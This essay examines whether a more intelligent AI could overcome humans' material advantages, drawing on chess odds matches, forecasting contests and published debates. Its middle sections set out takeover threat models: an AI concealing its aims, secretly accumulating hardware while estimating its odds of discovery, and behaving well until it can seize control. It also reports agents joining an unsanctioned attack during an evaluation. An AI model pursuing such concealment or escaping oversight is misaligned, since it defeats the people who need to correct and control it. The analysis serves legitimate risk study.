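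A few weeks later, Nakamura played again, this time with an extra rook, and lost 9.5–4.5 despite also moving first in eight of the 14 games (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). By the Elo formula, he performed 338 points below the engine with an extra knight and 130 below with an extra rook, so the bigger handicap improved his performance by about 200 points. Kaufman now values a missing knight at about 3 and a missing rook at about 4, on a scale where one particular pawn is 1. He considers the traditional values right only for the endgame, which fits titotal's trouble with the rook in the corner.

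Engines have improved most at queen odds. An early version of Leela without a queen played at around 1800 on the website Lichess, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that by December 2025, a person needed to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even with Leela at these odds in blitz, and that a new network had just added about 50 points more. If the break-even rating is 2400, someone rated 1100 would expect one point in about 1,800 games. With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. titotal doesn't mention playing against a clock and would certainly do better at a slower speed, but the difference is still enormous.

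In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters and nine international masters tried, with three minutes a game plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, succeeded, by 20–14. He had a losing score on his first day and credited his success partly to earlier practice against the queen-odds version.

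| Date | Human side | Handicap | Time per player | Engine's share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Smerdon | knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | 17% |
| Autumn 2024 | Lenderman | knight | 15 min + 10 s | 83% |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | knight | 60 min + 30 s | 44% |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 88% |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s | 68% |
| November 2025 | 17 players, average rating 2166 | rook | 90 min + 30 s | 71% |
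| March 2026 | Xiong | queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 41% |

Komodo played the first of these matches, and versions of Leela played the rest. Most of the figures come from Kaufman or others involved with the engines. Kaufman runs the bots on his home computers and has an interest in their success, though anyone can replay many of the games online.

### Why the clock matters

In the discussion of Kaufman (2026), *Queen for Knight challenge*, the programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz results prove very little because people overlook simple things when they have to hurry. Kaufman agreed that his bots would rate several hundred points lower in long games.

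A player with an extra rook has a winning position and keeps it unless they make mistakes. The engine can only prolong the game and make mistakes likely. Beating Leela in the queen-for-knight challenge took more than 70 moves on average. Small risks add up over that many moves, as they do in AI agents' long tasks. A player with a 1% chance of a fatal error on each move gets through all 70 safely 49% of the time, or 70% of the time if extra thought halves the error rate. One extra second per move adds more than a minute to a three-minute allowance over 70 moves.

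Slow games are therefore the better test of how far skill can offset a material disadvantage, and the engine's record in them is weaker. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked for IBM on the 1997 match between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, played Leela at knight odds with an hour a game. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) reports that he led 4–3 before the last game, and he won the match by one point. Naphth had announced in *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) that the engine would examine 20,000 positions a move. The match took place a month before the new search method came into use.

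*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes the largest test at a slow speed, held on 29 November 2025. Players rated from 1900 to 2463 played 31 games against Leela at rook odds, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed, in up to 12 games at once, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. No player beat Leela with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some lost with over 90%. The players were good, but rated several hundred points below the world's best, although the field was young and probably better than its ratings suggest.

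Two estimates of how much extra time helps a player roughly agree. Kaufman thinks that tripling a player's time adds about 200 Elo points. In a 60-move game, a player had about two hours in Jerusalem and five minutes in Nakamura's matches. That is 24 times as long, or nearly three triplings, which gives about 580 points. The project's own comparison of Leela's results at the two speeds gives about 600. Both estimates are Kaufman's, so they aren't fully independent, and the opponents were very different. Still, they suggest that the engine overcomes much of its disadvantage at blitz because its opponent has so little time to think.

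The Leela project estimates that in slow games its engine would break even with a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and with one rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. The best players are rated well above 2600, so they should still win slow games with an extra knight. Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, thinks they would also learn from any match they drew and do better in the next. The Leela team expects its engine to beat the best players one day even without a rook.

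A human player can also play for a draw. Leela usually allows a draw by repetition when it is still far behind. In the discussion of the rook match, a player rated 2082 on Lichess posted three games he had drawn against the rook-odds version. He locked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth between two squares, in one game for most of 125 moves.

### What counts as material outside chess

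In a struggle for control, the equivalents of pieces would be computing hardware, money, legal authority, physical force and numbers. At first, an AI acting against its owners' wishes would hold almost none of these in its own right, and it couldn't sign a contract or call the police. titotal argues that some level of disadvantage must be too great for any intelligence to overcome, and that an AI caught early might face all the world's armies while still relying on people for its servers and electricity.

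The principle is sound, but we can't infer from chess how much disadvantage skill can offset elsewhere. titotal expects that people would need an advantage worth far more than a queen, since generals have often won while heavily outnumbered. Even in chess, the amount of material that skill can offset has changed a great deal in five years, although the rules stayed the same and engines were already far better than people in 2020.

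People have misjudged how much disadvantage skill can offset, in both directions. Three quarters of those who answered a survey before Smerdon's match predicted a resounding win for Komodo, and hardly anyone predicted a close result. Smerdon suspects that people find the two advantages hard to compare, so they look at either the gap in strength or the missing piece and predict a rout. Nakamura made the opposite mistake in 2025 when he expected the extra rook to help him more than it did. Forecasts of a conflict between people and AI often stress either intelligence or resources in the same way, and they have nothing like chess's ratings and long history of odds games to learn from.

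Some differences from chess favour people. A chess player isn't allowed to unplug the opponent, and under the rules for Kaufman's next challenge, games won because the engine crashed or lost its connection don't count. In a struggle for control, such wins would count, and people could cut off a system's power, revoke its passwords or seize its machines, provided they knew which machines to seize and acted in time. They could also change the rules, for instance by forbidding AI systems to hold money.

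The limits on an AI's practice also favour people. Leela's odds versions had played over a million games by December 2025, and their developers could retrain them after disappointing results. An AI planning to take control could rehearse in simulation, but it would have few chances to learn from real attempts, because a failed one would put its opponents on guard. People who are already in control also need only the equivalent of a draw, but this would not end the contest as it does in chess, because an AI that was still running could try again.

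### Gaining resources before the conflict

Other differences favour the AI. Both chess players can see the whole board and know that the game has begun. An AI could hide its aims and choose when to start an open conflict, or never start one. titotal argues that secret information, new technology, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies also help the more intelligent side in the real world. An official who changed sides, for example, would weaken one side and strengthen the other, which no chess piece can do.

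The handicap can also shrink before the contest starts. Komodo could do nothing about Smerdon's extra knight before their game, but an AI could spend years earning money, renting computers and making itself useful to powerful people before any conflict. If it gained a decisive strategic advantage in that time, the humans' initial lead would no longer matter. One reader of titotal's post objects that the scenario of an AI caught early assumes too much, because detecting deceit is also a battle of wits and a superintelligence wouldn't reveal itself until it was sure to win.

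This is the best objection to applying titotal's result to AI, but it leaves out the risk of discovery. Financial records, electricity use, or helpers who talk could expose a hidden AI. Suppose an AI secretly controls $1 million worth of hardware and doubles it every three months. It would pass $1 billion after ten doublings, or two and a half years. If people had a 5% chance of discovering it each month, it would have a 21% chance of staying hidden that long. With a 1% monthly chance of discovery, it would have a 74% chance. Faster growth would shorten the wait but would probably attract more attention.

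Those rates are invented. Also, an AI that gained resources openly, by doing profitable work for willing customers, would have much less to hide. Its owners might see the growth as a success and have no reason to stop it. The AI would need to hide only its intentions, which bank records and electricity bills don't reveal.

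## Long-range strategy and a human side that also uses AI

An AI that gathered resources in secret for years would need to plan years ahead, and better reasoning may not help much with such long plans. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that it wouldn't help enough. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and they accept, for the sake of argument, that someone could build a powerful AI with long-term goals of its own. But they doubt that it would have an insurmountable advantage over people who also use AI.

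### Barak and Edelman's argument

Barak and Edelman call a goal *short-term* if people can judge the result on its own merits, like a bridge design or a piece of software. A goal is *long-term* if it needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out, like maximising a company's value over the next decade. By this definition, winning a chess game is short-term and taking over the world is long-term. The argument then needs the following:

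1. The further ahead a plan reaches, the less better reasoning improves it, because the world becomes too unpredictable.
2. AI systems with only short-term goals will be powerful, and people will have them.
3. The opponent of an AI with long-term goals is therefore people equipped with AI, not people alone.

Conclusion: the AI's special advantage would lie in long-range planning, where extra skill is worth least, so it wouldn't dominate.

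Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can justify a proposal in terms the human boss understands, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might instead choose a move like a queen sacrifice in chess, which only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves can justify. Its board would have to follow the plan blindly, perhaps for years. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such plans work in the real world, where events keep departing from the tree.

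Their main analogy is weather forecasting. Large computer simulations easily beat simple rules a few days ahead, but the advantage disappears at longer range, where historical averages do about as well. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast that starts with an error of *ε* reaches an intolerable error *E* after

d × log₂(E/ε)

days. Suppose errors double every two days and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. It lasts about 20 days. Starting with measurements a thousand times more precise extends it to 40 days, and a million times more precise to 60. So a millionfold improvement only triples the range.

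Barak and Edelman claim only that small causes can have large effects in politics and business, not that either is strictly chaotic. Some things stay predictable for decades, such as how many 40-year-olds a country will have, but a simple rule predicts those well enough that extra intelligence adds little.

The case for powerful short-term systems depends on how developers train AI. GPT-3's training scored its predictions one token at a time. If GPT-3 optimized its total score over a long text, it could write "blah" repeatedly, scoring badly on the first few tokens and then predicting each further "blah" almost perfectly. It doesn't do this because its training never rewarded accepting worse scores now to get better ones later.

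Training a system directly on long-range goals is hard. If every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.004% of attempts get through 1,000 steps, so the system rarely has a success to learn from. AlphaZero could return to any earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do with a company or a war.

This was more reassuring in 2022 than it is now. Developers have since built agents that complete software tasks that would take a person a day or two, and customers want them to handle longer ones. As the tasks get longer, it becomes harder to say which systems have only short-term goals.

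### What the Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman support the premise about long horizons with data that Dal Bó and colleagues collected on Swedish men, who took a cognitive test on entering the army. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average, and about 16% of people score above 1.

| Occupation | Average score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
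| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The average head of a large firm scored higher than about 80% of men and the average doctor higher than about 88%, yet the heads of large firms earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. They also think it implausible that companies would pay so much and still choose the wrong people.

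The data show that companies don't choose their leaders by test scores alone, but they are poor evidence that reasoning matters less over long horizons. Among heads of firms, scores rise with the size of the firm. Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as longer-range, so by their own criterion, the heads who make longer-range decisions tend to score higher, not lower.

We should also expect a moderate average score if leadership needs several qualities. Suppose nine independent qualities, including reasoning, matter equally, and companies pick the top 1% of people by total score. The people chosen would average only 0.89 standard deviations above the mean in reasoning, close to the Swedish figure, even though reasoning counts as much as any other quality. Someone average in the other eight qualities could match their average total by scoring eight standard deviations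 above the mean in reasoning. No person scores that high, but a machine might have an equivalent advantage. We can't tell from the averages how much such an extreme advantage would help.

The classification of occupations is doubtful too. One reader objected that scientists also pursue long-term programmes. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, but it wasn't obvious that his outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. In addition, medical schools select students partly by grades, so doctors' scores may reflect the entrance requirements as much as the demands of the job.

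### How short-range advantages add up

Even if nobody can see far ahead, a side with a small short-range advantage can build it into a large one. Suppose two investment funds start with the same amount of money and each make one decision a week, never looking more than a week ahead. A right decision adds 10% to a fund's money and a wrong one removes 10%. If one fund is right 55% of the time and the other 50%, the better fund will typically have about 180 times as much money as the other after ten years.

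In practice, rivals copy a successful method, and large bets move prices against the bettor. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That return was one of the best in Kalshi's history, so luck presumably helped. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, started with $100,000 and gained 6% over the summer.

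Speed also makes foresight less necessary. A ship's crew that checks its position every hour can manage with a much worse forecast of the currents than one that checks weekly. Similarly, an AI that notices a setback within minutes and changes its plan doesn't need to have predicted it.

An AI could also gain an advantage by pursuing many plans and dropping the ones that fail. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman have to show that none would. That is fair, although a failed attempt can alert people to the AI's other plans.

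Barak and Edelman can answer that people with short-term AI would enjoy these advantages too, since Summer is a person using AI. Compounding favours whichever side makes more good short-range decisions, whether or not that side is an autonomous AI. Which side does so depends partly on how freely people let their own systems act.

### The Metaculus Cup and other forecasting tests

Forecasting competitions test foresight more directly than data on Swedish men's occupations do. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. No AI had won it before. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI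 Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the previous Cup and Preseen's system took third.

The Cup is an imperfect comparison of judgment. It has only about fifty questions, so luck matters, and the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Points also go to those who stay closest to the truth for longest, which rewards answering every question and updating often. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. It apparently beat over a thousand people mainly by answering more questions than they did, which is easy for software because it doesn't get tired or bored.

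Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the scores below, zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative number means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
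| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | no |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest score, from the same season as the Cup that AI won. The four best individuals were all human, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Metaculus notes that in spring the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Combining more bots didn't help, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

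Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a different set of questions. However, the institute last collected predictions from superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) in 2024, and it compares them with today's AI using a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

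Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held so far, but only narrowly. AI has drawn level with trained people after trailing badly in mid-2025. If people are already close to the limit of what anyone can know, the bots should now stop improving relative to them. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to be statistically significant, which fits that view, but two seasons are too few to tell whether the bots have reached a limit or only paused.

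Part of the bots' success comes from speed and breadth rather than better judgment. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and following Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The forecaster estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. People therefore often have to rely on judgment where a machine has time to look up the facts.

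### Whether people still lead on long-range questions

The Cup covers only four months, and a struggle for control could last years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years. Hindustan Times adds that good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously. So the claim that people still lead at long range is one expert's opinion. If it were true, it would also be a problem for Barak and Edelman, because some kind of skill would still make a difference years ahead.

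Some evidence suggests that skill lets people forecast much further ahead. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But the comparison doesn't show whether still greater skill would multiply the range by five again or add another 240 days, and neither result would show how well anyone could forecast decades ahead.

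Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that long-range tests are rare because researchers don't want to wait fifty years for results. An ideal experiment would remove everything an AI knows about recent history and have it forecast from an earlier date.

The same essay describes a weakness in AI forecasting that matters more for strategy. Forecasters in competitions predict what will happen, but a strategist needs to know what would happen if she did one thing rather than another. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there think it is still worse at them than top superforecasters. They are now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, because they can reload a saved game, change a single decision and compare the results.

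Forecasters have been especially bad at predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September. People planning a defence against future AI systems may therefore misjudge their opponent even a few months ahead.

### Power from technology and institutions

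Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to doubt that superior reasoning would decide a struggle for control. They argue in their 2025 essay that the important property is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People owe their power to technology and institutions rather than to raw intelligence, which has no single scale, especially across species.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, compares this to arguing that no machine can be larger than a person because size has no single definition. A long, thin snake may or may not be larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was more intelligent than a tree shrew.

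The reply weakens the doubt about measurement but not the point about power. Mozart could do more than a shrew partly because other people had built his pianos and paved his roads. Barak and Edelman make the same point with Newton, who wasn't necessarily smarter than Archimedes but had more to build on because he lived later.

Yet the importance of technology and institutions only partly favors people. A language model trains on much of what humanity has written, so it begins with knowledge that took people thousands of years to accumulate, and it can use many of their tools. It would have a harder time acquiring institutions, though it could influence them by advising the people who run them.

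The two sides also disagree about whether human experts are near the limit of possible performance. The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most skilled in a city of a million. Individual superforecasters surpassed the professional pundits who might have seemed to mark the limit of forecasting in 1980, and teams of superforecasters then surpassed the individuals. This history makes it risky to declare any record final, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. The group concedes that forecasting is one of the more plausible fields for a limit near human performance.

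Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate how AI spreads with about 50 uses of software that predicts individual outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most rely on statistical methods that are decades old, because institutions are cautious about tools they can't easily test. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. The adopters that matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

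Slow adoption would keep a hostile AI out of many important systems, but it would also leave hospitals, banks and ministries without the AI tools that are supposed to make the human side a match for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect learning to be slow where mistakes are costly. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing itself, while self-driving cars took over two decades because developers couldn't let them crash freely. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't have to take decades. A system that learned as much from each hour on the road as a person does could learn far faster. That is possible in principle, but it assumes an improvement that nobody has yet demonstrated across tasks.

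The deepest disagreement is about AI improving AI. The AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years this will produce systems so capable that today's calculations about what AI can't do no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to be automated gradually. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI's draw with ten professional forecasters in 2026 is very weak evidence about how a contest with its successors would go.

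### MIRI and the reliability of people's own AI

Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI systems by auditing them before use, monitoring them afterwards and limiting their access to what they need. The best defence against fraudulent emails, for example, is to filter them and protect the recipient's computer, because a model can't distinguish the emails that will be used for fraud from the others it writes. The AI Futures Project thinks such methods suit systems of roughly human ability. For a much stronger opponent, it prefers a comparison with espionage. A good password stops an ordinary criminal, but an intelligence agency also has to worry that its own employees are working for the other side.

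The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, goes further in *The Problem*, claiming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would overcome human defences as surely as a chess engine beats a person. *The Problem* argues that such an AI would be even harder to outmanoeuvre in the real world than at chess, because reality offers many more ways to attack.

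MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about two centuries of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that experiments would be a bottleneck, but argues that the scientists could plan each one as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and could favour very small machines or microbes, which can be tested faster. They would then win for the same reason that a modern army would defeat one from the 11th century.

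This argument largely avoids Barak and Edelman's premise about long horizons. Inventing a better weapon is a short-term goal by their definition, because its makers can test it, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to be very good at such work. If a system could build something next month that nobody could resist, it wouldn't need to foresee the politics of the next decade.

The dispute is then about whether people would have equally good AI working for them. Barak and Edelman think they would, and suggest using it to prove mathematically that important software is secure, which would also help against human hackers. MIRI doubts that people could trust that AI. In its view, solving hard problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal persistently, so the most useful assistants would also be the most likely to resist control. An AI could behave well until it had a real chance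 to take over.

The speed figure of 10,000 is an assumption, and the chess comparison leaves out the handicaps that let titotal beat Stockfish. MIRI's doubt about trusting AI systems has more support. The OpenAI agents that joined an unsanctioned attack in July 2026 were working in their own developer's evaluation. Their behaviour shows that owning an AI system isn't enough to keep it on your side, though it doesn't show that the agents wanted power.

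### What people add to AI

A human side equipped with AI also needs its people to contribute something. The competition described in *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence. It had 17 prediction problems from six industries, such as forecasting which patients will return to hospital. In October 2025, 29 teams worked on them for ten days with any AI tools they liked. The researchers later gave the same problems to AI systems alone.

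In each problem, an entrant ranked *r* among *n* scored (*n* + 1 − *r*)/*n*, so first place scored 1 and third place out of 20 scored 0.9. Entrants who skipped a problem scored 0. The researchers averaged the scores within each industry and then across industries.

| Entrant | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Best human team using AI | 0.860 |
| MorphMind (best AI agent) | 0.510 |
| Claude Code (AI agent) | 0.458 |
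| GPT-5.5, asked once per problem | 0.415 |
| GPT-4o, asked once per problem | 0.183 |
| Median human team using AI | 0.156 |

The best agent would have come ninth, and Luo and colleagues attribute the winners' lead to human judgment. The teams' reports give examples. Some participants compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges, which the data didn't contain. Others rejected elaborate methods that an AI had suggested because the methods made their results worse, or chose a model with a slightly lower test score because they suspected the higher score was a fluke. Several teams tried fully autonomous agents and abandoned them.

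The size of the lead is harder to interpret. The agents had ten minutes per problem, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions for each. Luo and colleagues also designed the problems so that standard methods would do badly, for instance by hiding important information in images. They conclude that people and AI together do better than either alone, but no team worked without AI, so they did not compare the combination with people alone. Most teams, despite having a person in charge, scored below the agents, partly because they skipped problems.

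Barak and Edelman note that in chess, teams of people and engines consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person would now add nothing. The lack of tournaments is weak evidence of this, since organisers may simply have lost interest, but few people would expect a player to improve on a modern engine's moves.

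Data science could follow the same path. GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as the much older GPT-4o on the AgentDS problems. But a chess engine has complete information about the position, whereas a doctor or a factory manager often knows things that nobody has written down. People should remain useful for longer where they have information that the machine lacks, at least until someone gives it to the machine.

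### Approval as the bottleneck

People may want to approve an AI's work even after they can no longer improve it, because approval is a way of keeping control. In that case, the bottleneck formula applies to reviewers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an *Ars Technica* report on a study in which programmers using AI coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review absorbed the gains. The summary gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

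Suppose a team writes 10 changes to its software a week and its reviewer can check 12. With AI, the team writes 20. If the reviewer keeps to her usual standard, the team releases 12 changes a week, a gain of 20% rather than 100%. The other eight join her queue every week, and after ten weeks she has nearly seven weeks of work waiting. To keep up with 20, she would have to spend 40% less time on each.

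The human limits that AI was supposed to remove therefore return when a person has to approve the AI's changes. The reviewer reads slowly, can examine only one change at a time and may not know every field the AI has drawn on. She also gets tired, though the studies of radiologists suggest that a normal day's fatigue would lower her accuracy by only a few percentage points. The volume of work is likely to be a bigger problem.

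In a contest, delay can do more harm than the occasional mistake. Suppose two equally capable systems each need a minute to choose a step, but one acts immediately and the other waits an hour for someone's approval. The first takes 61 steps for every one the second takes. The AI-equipped humans Barak and Edelman describe might therefore have AI as good as their opponent's and still lose because they used it more cautiously.

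People can avoid some of this delay by approving a type of action in advance. Banks already let software block a suspicious card payment at once, and the customer can complain later. A network's defenders could let an AI disconnect any computer that behaves strangely. This works well when a mistake is easy to reverse. Few governments would want to give advance permission for a military strike, so an opponent that needs no permission would keep its advantage there.

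Better checking tools would help too. Barak and Edelman point out that checking a solution is generally easier than finding it, so a simple program or a less capable person can sometimes check the work of a much stronger system. Computers already check some of OpenAI's mathematical proofs. But by Barak and Edelman's own definition, nobody can confidently assess a long-term strategy before someone carries it out, so a minister who approves an AI's ten-year plan has to take much of it on trust, however long she spends reading it.
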